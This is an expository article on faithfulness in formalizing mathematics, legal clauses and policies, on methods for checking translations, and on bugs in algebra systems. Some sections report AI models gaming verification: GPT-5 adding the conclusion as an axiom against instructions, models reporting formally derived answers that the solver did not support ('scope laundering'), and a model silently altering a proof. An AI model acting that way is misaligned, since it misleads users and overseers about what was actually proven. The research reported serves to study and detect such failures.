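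Erdős Problem 124 shows how hard it can be to decide which question a formal statement should express. In November 2025, an AI system called Aristotle proved a version of it in Lean. In the online discussion *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of Erdős's problems, confirmed that Erdős had asked this version in at least one source, but the original paper asked a harder one, which the proof did not appear to address. Erdős may have miswritten the easier version, though Bloom called this speculation. The formal statement also contained an unintended extra premise, which did no harm because, according to *Formal Conjectures* (2026), Aristotle's proof didn't use it.

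### When one model translates and proves

A weak translation makes a proof easier, so a model that has to deliver a proof might benefit from translating the problem weakly. Kim and colleagues tested whether models do this, using 303 logic problems, 203 from the FOLIO collection and 100 from Multi-LogiEval. Each problem gives premises in English and asks whether a conclusion follows.

Lean has no library of facts about these stories, so the model writes every premise itself as an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Lean doesn't prevent it from writing the conclusion as an axiom too. The study defines "formalization gaming" as an unfaithful translation that allows a proof that a faithful translation would not. The definition doesn't require the model to intend this.

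GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 solved every problem three times under each condition. If Lean rejected the code, the model received the error messages and could revise it. In the unified design, a model wrote the translation and the proof together, under one of three sets of instructions:

- In the baseline condition, it chose the answer itself.
- In the directed condition, it had to prove a given answer, "true" in one run and "false" in another, or report failure.
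- In the nudged condition, it also received a hint that a literal translation might not be enough, and the prompt no longer included an example of reporting failure.

Lean accepted the code in 87–99% of cases. In the baseline condition, the models answered 85–87% of the FOLIO problems correctly and 70–72% of the other problems. They often reported that they couldn't tell, and 94–98% of their definite answers were right. In the other two conditions, they mostly reported failure when they were asked to prove the wrong answer. Kim and colleagues found no systematic gaming in the unified design, even with the hint.

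Claude Opus 4.5 also judged the translations behind 124 definite answers that the benchmark marked wrong, and found 95 of them faithful. A faithful translation with a valid proof can't lead to a wrong answer, so in those cases either the benchmark must be wrong, the question ambiguous or Claude's judgment mistaken. Unfaithful translations made up a larger share of the errors with the hint (17 of 49) than without it (12 of 75).

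Some benchmark faults are easy to recognize. One FOLIO story states that James works in the lab and also that he doesn't. Lean can prove anything from a contradiction, so a model that translates such a story faithfully can prove both "true" and "false". Kim and colleagues found seven FOLIO problems with contradictory premises and one with a wrong label. Before they removed these, each model had proved both answers for 7 to 11 problems in each of the directed and nudged conditions. Afterwards, the number was 0 to 4.

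In the first stage of the two-stage design, the model wrote the translation and left the proof blank. In the second, it received the original text and the finished translation, with instructions to add a proof and change nothing else. Accuracy fell to 70–76% on FOLIO and 59–66% on Multi-LogiEval.

GPT-5 added axioms in the second stage in 107 of 909 runs, against its instructions. Kim and colleagues excluded two runs because of dataset faults and examined the other 105. In 59, the model added the conclusion itself as an axiom. In others, it added common knowledge or invented facts, and in 12 the additions introduced a contradiction. The model tended to add axioms after failing to find a proof. The design did not let it go back and repair the translation, which may have encouraged the additions.

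DeepSeek-R1 added an axiom in only one run. Its errors were in the first stage, where there was no earlier version to compare with. One problem states that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo and asks whether it won the most at the last summer Olympics. The missing rule is that winning the most medals in the host city means winning the most at the games held there.

GPT-5 translated the premise faithfully as a claim about a place and couldn't derive the conclusion. It then added the conclusion as an axiom but still reported "uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as a claim about the games, which made the premise identical to the conclusion. It had noted in its written reasoning that this reading "would make the theorem trivial". Its answer, "true", matched the benchmark, and the judge didn't detect the mistranslation.

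Fixing the translation before the proof begins is useful because a simple comparison of the two stages then reveals an added axiom. But that comparison can't detect a translation that was wrong from the start. The judge missed other errors as well. In one story, DeepSeek-R1 turned "a design by Max" into a design that Max adores. Kim and colleagues checked 50 of the judge's verdicts by hand and found six such misses. The unified design may therefore have produced more unfaithful translations than the study counted. Newer models may also behave differently.

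### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

The missing Olympic rule is common knowledge, and most readers would supply it without noticing. Legal texts routinely rely on such assumptions. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) studied clauses from real non-disclosure agreements, where the task was to decide whether a clause implies a given statement, contradicts it or leaves it open.

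They first relabeled an existing dataset by the strict test from the Sunday example, under which a statement follows from a clause only if the clause can't be true while the statement is false. This moved 71 examples from "follows" to "open". In one example, a clause allows the recipient to use information only for the purpose for which it was disclosed. A lawyer may conclude that the recipient can't use it for purposes other than those stated in the agreement. Strictly, this doesn't follow, because the information could have been disclosed for a purpose not stated in the agreement.

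Five models then translated the clauses and statements into logic. In one version of the experiment, the SMT solver Z3 decided the result. In the other, the model that wrote the formulas also classified them, using a prompt that told it to run the solver.

| Model | Model classified the formulas | Z3 classified the formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 69.1% | 48.3% |
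| GPT-OSS-120B | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.6% | 42.1% |

Always answering "open" would have scored 48%, and for three of the models the solver version did about as well as that or worse. One reason was faulty code. After three rounds of repair, Llama's programs were still unusable in 29% of cases and DeepSeek's in 24%. Another reason was missing premises. Z3 often returned "open" for statements that did follow, because the translation left out an assumption linking the clause to the statement.

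The models scored higher without Z3, but their answers often didn't come from the formulas. They reported that the clause implied or contradicted a statement when Z3 showed that the same formulas neither proved nor disproved it. Wang and colleagues call this "scope laundering". Its rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS to 52.5% for Qwen, though Qwen's rate was 28.6% when invalid programs were excluded. A user would believe that such an answer had been formally derived, when the model had reasoned informally.

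Translations also contained premises that the contract lacked. For a clause requiring a party to return all materials on request, the model added rules about permissions and about duties that outlast the contract. The prompt had asked the model to write down the assumptions behind the contract, so it had to distinguish legitimate assumptions from invented ones. The two human annotators also found this hard. They agreed on 81% of the labels and disagreed mostly about whether a statement followed from the contract or was left undetermined by it. The version of *Know Your Limits* at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, identifies this unclear boundary, rather than hallucination, as the main difficulty.

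Mathematicians leave things unstated too, though much less often. *Formal Conjectures* describes a Google DeepMind collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, in which contributors have fixed 291 misformalizations. Such errors can arise because the translator misread a clear text, the text left out a detail, or the text itself was wrong. At least 83% of the errors arose in translation.

The rest required changing the question or stating something it had left unsaid. Attempts to formalize Erdős Problem 978, for example, showed that the published wording lacked several conditions, including that a certain number is not a power of two.

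### Formalizing whole books and research papers

AI agents now formalize entire textbooks, and the usual measure of success is whether Lean accepts the code with no gaps in the proofs. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (Meek, Ge and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the statements in three such projects match their sources. DeepSeek-V4-Pro compared each Lean statement with the corresponding text and counted it as acceptable if it was equivalent or stronger.

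| Project | Subject | Statements judged | Different from the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMath | Numerical methods for differential equations | 95 | 42% |
| M2F | Analysis | 1,864 | 25% |
| RepoProver | Algebraic combinatorics | 1,438 | 18% |

OpenMath, the researchers' own project, had no unfinished proofs or added axioms, yet it had the highest share of statements that differed from the source. Most of the differences they confirmed by hand weakened the statement. One theorem in the book holds for square matrices of every size n, but the agent proved it only for n = 1 to 7, as seven separate theorems. One definition in the book introduces three quantities, but the Lean version introduces only one. Other theorems gained premises that aren't in the book, such as a bound on the size of a matrix.

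The figures are approximate. Two of the researchers regraded 20 OpenMath statements by hand. They agreed with all 10 "acceptable" verdicts but only 8 of the 10 "different" ones, so 42% is probably slightly too high. For M2F, the judge mostly compared the Lean code with the system's own descriptions, not with the textbook. If the system misread the book and made the same mistake in both the code and the description, the comparison would not reveal it. Meek and colleagues suggest that the projects differ because Lean's main library covers some subjects much better than others. Where coverage is poor, the agent has to write the definitions as well.

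Research papers have the same problem. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. According to the Xena post, about 38 of these Lean files don't state the main theorem of the paper. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the file proves the conjecture, but a reader who knows only that the paper comes with Lean code could easily assume it does.

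Even when a file states the right theorem, reading the statement can take a lot of work. An AI system built by the company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases on the list. He writes that the system's success in proving the statement is by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If a faulty definition had left one of these groups off the list, the classification would be false and no valid proof could exist.

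## Checking that the translation matches the question

A tool can accept a formal statement that doesn't say what the user meant, so a builder needs other ways to check the translation. These range from trying a few numbers, which takes seconds, to having an expert read thousands of lines of definitions.

| Check | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Try cases with known answers | Wrong results on those cases | Errors that affect only other cases |
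| Try to prove the statement and its opposite | False statements, contradictory premises | True statements about something else |
| Translate back and formalize again | Steps that change the meaning | An error that survives the round trip |
| Compare independent translations | Ambiguity and isolated slips | Errors that all the translations share |
| Have an expert read the statement and its definitions | In principle, any mismatch | Details buried in long definitions |

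### Trying cases with known answers

The Goldbach conjecture says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, wrote a deliberately misleading version of it in Lean to see whether it would pass verification. The intended claim is that for every even n from 6 upwards there are odd primes p and q with p + q = n. Karazoupis replaced the equation with

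(p + q) − n = 0.

For ordinary integers, p + q = n and (p + q) − n = 0 mean the same thing. But in Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so the second equation holds whenever p + q is n or less. The primes 3 and 3 therefore satisfy it for every n of 6 or more. For n = 20, their sum is 6, and Lean evaluates 6 − 20 as 0.

The proof uses 3 and 3 every time. It relies on the standard definition of a prime and adds no axioms. Karazoupis submitted it to six kernel checks, and it passed them all. A kernel is the small core program that accepts or rejects a formal proof. The results were correct, because the proof is valid and the formal statement is true, but that statement is not the Goldbach conjecture.

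A single numerical test exposes the problem, since 3 + 3 is not 20. Karazoupis checked the pair against 999,998 even numbers, and it gave the correct sum only for 6.

The choice of test matters, though. Here are three pairs that someone might try for n = 20:

| Pair | p + q = 20 | (p + q) − 20 = 0 in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 17 | True | True |
| 17 and 17 | False | False |
| 3 and 3 | False | True |

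A tester who tried only correct pairs, or only pairs whose sum was too large, would miss the error. Tests should include wrong answers that the statement ought to reject, both too small and too large.

Testing works for statements that a program can evaluate. A program can't run through every continuous function, so for a theorem about all of them, the next easiest check is to run a prover on it.

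### Proving the statement and its opposite

If the original is a known theorem and a prover can prove the opposite of the formal version, the translation is wrong. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, give three Lean versions of the sentence "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum". (A compact set of real numbers is one that is closed and bounded.)

- The faithful version says that a non-empty compact set K contains a point x where f is at least as large as at every other point of K.
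- Another version omits "non-empty". It is false, because an empty set contains no point at all. The English sentence omits the condition too, since mathematicians take it for granted.
- In the remaining version the quantifiers are in the wrong order. For every y in K, it says, there is some x in K with f(y) ≤ f(x). This holds for any function whatever, because x can be y itself.

A prover can refute the version without "non-empty", but it can easily prove the version with swapped quantifiers. A very short proof of a hard theorem is therefore a warning sign of a mistranslation, as it was for the Goldbach statement.

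The same check exposes contradictory premises, as in the Sunday bonus question, because a prover can then derive both the conclusion and its opposite.

Negating a statement also reveals code that proves nothing, because code that only states a claim still compiles when the claim is negated. In a thread in the Zulip Chat Archive (2023), a record of Lean's discussion forum, a user posted code that stated an assertion connected with Goldbach but didn't prove it. Damiano Testa suggested putting a negation sign in front of the statement as an experiment.

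### Provability fingerprints

Mohammad and Sheikh's own method looks at what else a formal statement would imply. A language model reads the original sentence and writes a set of related statements, called probes. It also predicts which probes should follow from the original and which shouldn't. After a model has formalized the probes, Lean spends up to 30 seconds on each question about how a probe relates to the candidate translation F. The results form two lists:

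- The forward fingerprint contains every probe P for which Lean can prove "if F, then P".
- The backward fingerprint contains every probe P for which Lean can prove "if P, then F".

A mismatch with the predictions suggests that F is unfaithful. One of their examples is the theorem that a function continuous on a closed interval is uniformly continuous there. (Loosely, this means small steps in x produce small changes in the function, with the same tolerance everywhere.) The candidate translation dropped the word "closed", so it implied that 1/x is uniformly continuous between 0 and 1, which is false because 1/x grows without bound near 0.

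The method needs both lists because a candidate that is too strong implies everything the original implies, so it may pass every probe on the forward list. To get useful probes, the researchers make a faulty version of the original, for example by dropping a condition, and ask the model for probes that distinguish the two.

The method was tested on more than 2,000 sentences, each paired with a Lean statement. Many of the pairs had errors inserted by fixed rules. The table shows how many errors each method detected while wrongly flagging at most about 3% of the faithful statements.

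| Method | Errors detected | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| See whether Lean accepts the statement's form | 11.4% | 1 |
| Try to prove the statement | 41.2% | 18 |
| Translate back and compare the wording | 58.9% | 4 |
| Ask a language model to judge | 63.3% | 2 |
| Fingerprints | 89.6% | 26 |

Choosing the probes adaptively reduced the relative computation needed for fingerprints to 8, with almost no loss. On 384 model-written translations, the method's results matched experts' judgments nearly as well as those judgments matched each other. Using fingerprints to choose among four candidate translations and to prompt repairs reduced the share of unfaithful results from 19.4% to 10.3%.

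The method caught only 66% of type errors, such as confusing whole and real numbers. The researchers estimate that a probe aimed at such an error exposes it 31% of the time. Eight independent probes would then catch about 95%, since 1 − 0.69⁸ ≈ 0.95. The shortfall may come from overlapping probes, from proofs that Lean failed to find in time, or from the scoring, which allows some mismatches. The model that makes the predictions may also misread the sentence in the same way as the translator did. Mohammad and Sheikh recommend using the method to decide what experts should review first, not to replace them.

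### Translating back and formalizing again

Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, check a translation by sending it on a round trip:

1. A model formalizes the original rule.
2. In a separate call, the model describes the resulting formula in English without seeing the original.
3. In another separate call, it formalizes that description.
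4. Z3 looks for a situation in which one formula is true and the other false. If it returns "unsat", the formulas are equivalent. If it returns "sat", it can supply an example where they differ.
5. If they differ, a model examines all four texts and names the earliest step that changed the meaning.
6. The model repairs that step and redoes any later ones. The system allows up to three rounds of repair.

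The researchers applied this to 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code, such as those on passing, signalling and speed limits. For comparison, they also redid all three translations after each failure, without first diagnosing what went wrong.

| Translating model | Diagnosing model | Equivalent at first | After targeted repair | After redoing everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 67 | 128 | 97 |
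| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 92 | 124 | 127 |
| GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 92 | 136 | – |

GPT-5.2 diagnosed errors poorly. It attributed them to the first translation in 83% of the repair rounds, largely because the prompt instructed it to examine the steps in order and stop at the first fault. When the researchers removed that instruction and repeated the diagnosis on the failed cases, the share fell from 85% to 9%.

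These counts measure agreement between two formulas, and Z3 does not receive the original rule. In the Sunday bonus question, a model might wrongly write that people get a bonus if and only if they work on Sunday. An accurate description of that formula will include "if and only if", and an accurate second formalization will reproduce it, so Z3 will find the two formulas equivalent. Any error in the first translation goes undetected if the later steps are perfect. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge this problem and give the example of a condition that both formalizations omit.

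The repairs need careful interpretation for the same reason. When Claude diagnosed its own translations of the traffic rules, about three-quarters of the repairs changed only the English description or the second formalization. These repairs removed disagreements but left the formula that a system would use unchanged.

To test whether agreement indicates faithfulness, the researchers had a small language model compare each original rule with its English description. For Claude's translations, the small model judged the rule and description contradictory or unrelated for 12 of the 128 rules that passed and 3 of the 22 that failed, too few to show much. The difference was clearer for GPT-5.2, with 17 of the 124 that passed and 9 of the 26 that failed. The small model also makes mistakes on legal text.

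Some rules still failed after every kind of repair, often because of exceptions. The model would restate an exception as a positive rule, and the second formalization then inverted the meaning. A round trip can therefore fail even when the first translation is good.

The English description may be the most useful result of translating the question into a formula and back, because a traffic lawyer who can't read formulas can still read the description and notice that "if" has become "if and only if".

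### Comparing independent translations

A system can also have several models translate the original question separately and let a solver compare the results. Suppose one model writes the bonus rule as "if" and another as "if and only if". The solver finds a situation where the formulas differ, such as Ana getting a bonus without working on Sunday. The system can then ask the user whether someone who didn't work on Sunday can get a bonus.

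If every model makes the same assumption when translating a question, their formulas will match and nobody will question the assumption. Language models learn from similar text, so they are likely to interpret questions in similar ways. A majority vote doesn't solve this, because the models that share the assumption will all vote for the same formula.

*Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) compares voting with a different way of choosing among candidate formulas. In one example, the requirement is "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated". A lenient candidate accepts any valid credential. A stricter one requires both sides to present certificates, and a third also requires a signed token that authorizes payments. If the service must follow card-industry rules that require payment-specific authorization, only the candidate with the token is strict enough, no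 matter how many models choose another.

The method uses a solver to sort the candidate formulas by strictness. It starts from one that is strict enough, then considers progressively more lenient ones. Each time, a language model decides whether the extra cases the more lenient formula admits would still meet the requirement. The rule ends up stricter than necessary if the model wrongly rejects those cases, and it can let a violation through if the model wrongly accepts them.

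On 20 security requirements judged by experts, the method always chose a safe formula. Taking the largest group of equivalent formulas was unsafe in five cases. When the same model judged each candidate separately, without the ordering, it made an unsafe choice in five cases and rejected every candidate in six. But Acar and Goldweber found that the method made at least three unsafe choices among 152 further requirements.

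*FOL-Proof* (2026) describes a system that derives the possible readings of a sentence by fixed linguistic rules instead of asking another language model. The system certifies a formula that is equivalent to one of those readings and abstains if the check is inconclusive. This removes one source of shared errors, provided the rules produce only legitimate readings. But it doesn't determine which reading the speaker intended. For example, "All the guests haven't arrived" can mean that none have come or that some are missing.

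Logical equivalence is a much weaker test of a translation in mathematics than it is for traffic rules. A traffic rule can be obeyed or broken, and two equivalent formulas for it agree about every situation. But any two theorems are equivalent because both are always true. To prove "if A, then B" when B is a theorem, a prover can ignore A and prove B. Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026) point out in *SemantEq* that "5 is prime" and "the square root of 2 is irrational" are therefore equivalent in Lean.

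A better prover lets more unrelated theorems pass as equivalent. With two of four prompts, a language model proved that each statement implied the other for about two in five pairs that differed in meaning. BEq+, an earlier checker that restricts the search for proofs, accepted 54 of 100 unfaithful pairs chosen to test such checkers.

Fingerprints have the same weakness. Lean can prove both the theorem about maxima and the trivial version with swapped quantifiers, so each implies the other. The trivial version would therefore count as faithful under Mohammad and Sheikh's definition, which relies on provable equivalence. The 30-second limit helps to hide this because some of these empty proofs can't be found in time.

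Li and colleagues instead require a proof that turns each statement into the other using only permitted steps, such as rearranging its logic or rewriting it with an equation from Lean's library. A program checks that the proof follows these rules. It accepted none of 104 unfaithful pairs and, with the best prompt, 330 of 407 faithful ones. The method needs a trusted formal version to compare against, and a translation that copies a mistake from that version still passes.

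### How Amazon checks a formalized policy

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells Automated Reasoning checks, which compares chatbot replies with a company's written rules. Language models first turn a document, such as a staff handbook, into a policy made of formal rules and variables. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes a "fidelity report" that links each rule to the sentences in the document that support it. The report gives one score for how much of the document the policy covers and another for how accurately the rules represent it.

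The customer then tests the policy in two ways. In the first, the system generates situations that the formal rules allow, and someone who knows the subject decides whether they should be possible. AWS's *Test an Automated Reasoning policy* gives the example of a full-time employee who is eligible for parental leave after 3 months, although the company requires 12. A rule of the form "if full-time for 12 months, then eligible" allows this because, like the Sunday bonus rule, it doesn't exclude anyone who fails to meet the condition.

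The customer also writes sample questions and answers with the expected verdicts. These can reveal a bad translation, for example if the system records "2 years" as 2 months instead of 24.

When the product is in use, several models translate each exchange independently. The confidence score is the share of models whose translations agree, and the customer sets the minimum score. If the score is below that minimum, the system reports that the translation is ambiguous. Otherwise, a solver checks the translation against the policy. A wrong translation can still score 100%, for example if a variable has a vague description and every model translates "2 years" as 2 months.

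The verdict "valid" covers only what the models translated. AWS gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If the policy has no variable for fake notes, the system may mark the claim valid and list the fake note separately as untranslated.

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses from LLMs". This figure is a maximum for verdicts on chatbot replies. It doesn't measure what share of policies match their source documents or how often the system approves a wrong reply. Suppose 900 of 1,000 replies are correct and the system approves 891 (99%) of those. If it also approved 20 of the 100 wrong replies, about 2% of the approved replies would be wrong.

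A faulty policy would cause a different kind of error, because a reply that repeats the policy's mistake would still match the policy. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) states that the quality of the results depends on how well the customer defines the policy.

### Reading the statement and its definitions

An expert who reads the formal statement can catch errors that every automatic check has missed, but careful reading is hard. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, studied people reviewing changes to the rules that control access to cloud data. On the hardest task, reviewers were right 39% of the time, compared with 93% when they had a precise summary of the requests that a policy allows.

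For a Lean theorem, the reader can skip the proof but must read the statement and every definition it depends on. According to Buzzard's Xena post, this is usually easy for a Lean expert. Roughly one in eight of the Lean files in OpenAI's October release leave out the paper's main theorem, and reading the statements and definitions would have prevented any confusion about those files.

Checking a translation takes more work when Lean's main library lacks the necessary definitions. The file with Axiom's statement of the classification of finite simple groups imports more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, though only the about 5,600 lines of definitions affect the statement's meaning. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines beyond the main library. Readers can reduce the work by also testing definitions, for example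 by proving that a formally defined group has the published number of elements.

Having other AI systems check a translation has not always been enough to catch its errors. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) describes a Meta project from spring 2026 that translated material from 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. AI systems did most of the checking for faithfulness, and Lean users then looked at the results. The project had counted 56% of the target statements in one book as formalized, but Jack McCarthy reported that every one of those examined had a fatal error.

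### A correct theorem with a different proof

Even when the statement is right, the Lean proof may differ from the written one. Bastounis and colleagues show this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof based on the factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The model silently used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the resulting proof, which is valid even though the written one is wrong.

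Bastounis and colleagues' main example is OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. OpenAI published a paper and Lean code, and the researchers found two places where the code doesn't match the paper.

One is an estimate in Lemma 8.6. It concerns a function F of two periodic variables and another function, N⁻¹F, whose derivative in a certain direction is F. The size of N⁻¹F and its first m derivatives has these bounds:

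- In the paper, ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C ‖F‖ₘ₊₄.
- In the Lean code, ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K ‖F‖ₘ₊₅.

The subscripts show how many derivatives each measure includes, and C and K don't depend on F. The paper splits F into waves of different frequencies k. Applying N⁻¹ can enlarge a wave by a factor of about 1 + |k|, and taking m derivatives adds a factor of (1 + |k|)ᵐ. If F has m + 4 well-behaved derivatives, its waves shrink at least as fast as (1 + |k|)⁻⁽ᵐ⁺⁴⁾. Multiplying the three factors gives (1 + |k|)⁻³, which has a finite sum over all frequencies in two dimensions.

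The Lean proof uses a series with the power −4 instead, so it needs one more derivative of F. Its bound is weaker and doesn't confirm the one in the paper.

The other mismatch is in the argument that two solutions must be the same. The paper bounds a pressure term using only the size of the difference between their velocities. The Lean bound also depends on how sharply that difference varies in space, and the code proves it differently.

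When the researchers pointed GPT-6 Astra to each passage and asked for discrepancies, it found them in just over three minutes. They also report checking the paper and the code carefully by hand, which took much longer.

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct despite both mismatches, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Someone who only wants to know whether solutions can break down can rely on the Lean proof, if the formal theorem states that question faithfully. But a mathematician who wants to reuse Lemma 8.6 with m + 4 derivatives has to check the written argument, because the cited Lean code proves only the weaker version.

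### Is faithful translation harder than the halting problem?

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI can always translate mathematics faithfully. Their example uses an equation with a number n and several unknowns. A textbook defines n* as the smallest n for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets r = 1/(n* + 1) and includes the identity (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

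The remark is elementary algebra if r exists, but for some equations it doesn't. For example, x + y = n has a solution for every n, namely x = n and y = 0, so there is no n* and no r. A Lean translation can hide this, because Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. Then r = 1, the remark becomes 4 = 4, and Lean accepts it.

According to the theorem, no program can always decide whether n* exists for equations with nine or more unknowns. This holds even if the program has an oracle for the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops. The program could use the oracle to check whether the equation has a solution for each n in turn, but if there is a solution for every n, the search for n* never ends. More elaborate definitions raise the difficulty without limit, which is the basis for the claim that faithful translation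 is harder than any computational problem.

The proof assumes that the translator must always either give a faithful translation or say that none is possible. The theorem doesn't apply to a translator that may answer "I don't know", much as a solver may return "unknown" to stay sound. The result also concerns an infinite family of cases and doesn't predict how often translations of ordinary questions go wrong. Similarly, the halting problem has no general solution, but the theorem prover that Manolios and coauthors combined with language models can show that many particular programs finish.

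Bastounis and colleagues treat the existence of n* as something that a faithful translator has to settle, but one can also see it as a separate mathematical problem that the translation should leave visible. A reader can understand the textbook's remark without knowing whether n* exists. A translator could express it without an oracle as "if there is such an n*, and r = 1/(n* + 1), then (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1".

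Lean's default value is a practical danger whichever view is right, because Lean gives no warning when it uses that value in place of a number that doesn't exist. A builder can guard against this by requiring a separate proof that the number exists whenever a formal statement refers to "the smallest" or "the largest" of something.

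## How algebra systems and solvers return wrong answers

Even a faithful translation leads to a wrong answer if the tool makes a mistake. Algebra systems and solvers are very large programs. *Solidifying Modern SMT Solvers* (Winterer, 2024) reports that Z3 has about 506,000 lines of code and cvc5, the other leading SMT solver, about 628,000.

Besides programming mistakes, errors can arise when a tool applies an algebra rule that holds only under certain conditions and leaves those conditions out of its output. The program around the tool also sometimes interprets the output incorrectly.

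| Failure | Example | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain bug | A determinant of whole numbers comes out as −3.26 × 10⁹⁷⁶⁸ | 1.95 × 10⁹⁷⁶² |
| Unstated assumption | √(x²) becomes x | −x if x is negative |
| Division by a possible zero | ax = a becomes x = 1 | Any x if a is 0 |
| Lost solution | x² = x becomes x = 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Spurious solution | √x = x − 2 gives 1 and 4 | Only 4 |
| Rounding | (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0 | 1 |
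| No result read as "no" | A solver runs out of time and the reply says that no solution exists | Undecided |

### A determinant with two wrong values

A determinant is a single number computed from a square grid of numbers, called a matrix. For a two-by-two matrix with top row a, b and bottom row c, d, the determinant is ad − bc. Larger matrices take more work, but if every entry is a whole number, the calculation needs no rounding.

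In 1961, Karlin and Szegő proved that certain determinants built from polynomials are always positive. In *Misfortunes of a mathematicians' trio using Computer Algebra Systems*, Durán, Pérez and Varona (2013) describe their attempt to extend this result. They looked for counterexamples to their own conjectures by computing many determinants and checking whether any were negative. They used only whole numbers so that they could trust the results completely.

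One of three mathematicians, working in Mathematica, found some counterexamples. Another checked them in Maple and found that they were not counterexamples. The mathematicians rechecked their algorithms from scratch and concluded that one of the two systems had to be wrong. Mathematica then produced "counterexamples" to a theorem that Karlin and Szegő had proved, and it gave different outputs for the same input.

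Their original problem was too complicated to convince anyone else, so they found a simple recipe that often triggers the error:

1. Fill a 14 by 14 matrix with random whole numbers from −99 to 99.
2. Multiply each column by its own power of 10, from 10¹²³ for the first to 10¹⁴¹² for the last.
3. Add a random whole number from −999 to 999 to each entry, so that the entries don't all end in long rows of zeros.

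For one such matrix, they ran Mathematica's determinant function twice:

| Calculation | Determinant |
|---|---|
| Mathematica, first run | −3.26 × 10⁹⁷⁶⁸ |
| Mathematica, second run | −8.16 × 10⁹⁷⁶⁸ |
| Maple and SageMath | 1.95 × 10⁹⁷⁶² |

A rough check of the determinant's size supports the value from Maple and SageMath. Multiplying a column by a number multiplies the determinant by the same number. The 14 powers of 10 multiply to 10⁹⁷³³, and the small numbers added in the last step barely change the determinant, so dividing a result by 10⁹⁷³³ gives roughly the determinant of the original small matrix. For the value from Maple and SageMath, this is about 2 × 10²⁹, which is normal for a random matrix of this kind. For Mathematica's first value, it is about 3.3 × 10³⁵, over a million times larger.

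Mathematica may have calculated most of the determinant correctly. To the precision printed, its first value is the true one multiplied by a whole number, −1,672,467, and its second value is 2.5 times its first. These ratios would fit a mistake in one small factor of a number with almost 10,000 digits.

Durán and colleagues saw the error in Mathematica 8, released in 2010, and in later versions up to 9.0.1. They reported it in October 2013. Daniel Lichtblau, a developer at the company behind Mathematica, later explained the error in an online discussion (Lichtblau, 2014, *The Misfortunes of a Trio of Mathematicians Using Computer Algebra Systems*). The developers traced the first example to a typo, which they fixed in version 10.0.0. The typo had hidden a deeper bug, which they learned of only in August 2014, when the mathematicians sent examples that still failed. They fixed that bug in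 version 10.0.2. Older versions did not have the problem because they used a simpler and generally slower method.

### A determinant that never finished

*Beyond the Black Box* (Demeyer, Stein and Whitcher, 2016) traces a determinant bug in SageMath that also came from a fast method with several stages.

To find the determinant of a large matrix, the method first solves a system of equations with the matrix's entries as coefficients and random whole numbers on the right. The common denominator of the solution divides the determinant, and usually only a small factor is missing. For example, the matrix with rows 2, 0 and 0, 3 has determinant 6. The equations 2x = 1 and 3y = 1 have the solution x = 1/2, y = 1/3, and the common denominator is 6. With 2x = 2 and 3y = 1, the denominator is only 3, so the program still has to find the missing factor 2, which it does by computing the determinant's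 remainder on division by several prime numbers.

A mistake in a final stage like this could produce the pattern in Mathematica's wrong values, though Lichtblau doesn't say which algorithm Mathematica used.

In SageMath 5.6, the last stage of the calculation never finished for matrices between 51 by 51 and 63 by 63. For large primes, the code for remainders called the code for whole-number determinants, which called the code for remainders again. This loop affected those matrices because a recent change elsewhere had altered which primes counted as large.

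A user reported the problem in January 2013. Demeyer found the cause and wrote a fix, and another developer approved it two days after the report. The next release, less than a month later, included the fix and new automatic tests. Mathematica's users waited more than a year for a complete fix, but the two cases aren't equally hard. A calculation that never ends is easy to notice and does less harm than a wrong number.

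### Conditions that the output leaves out

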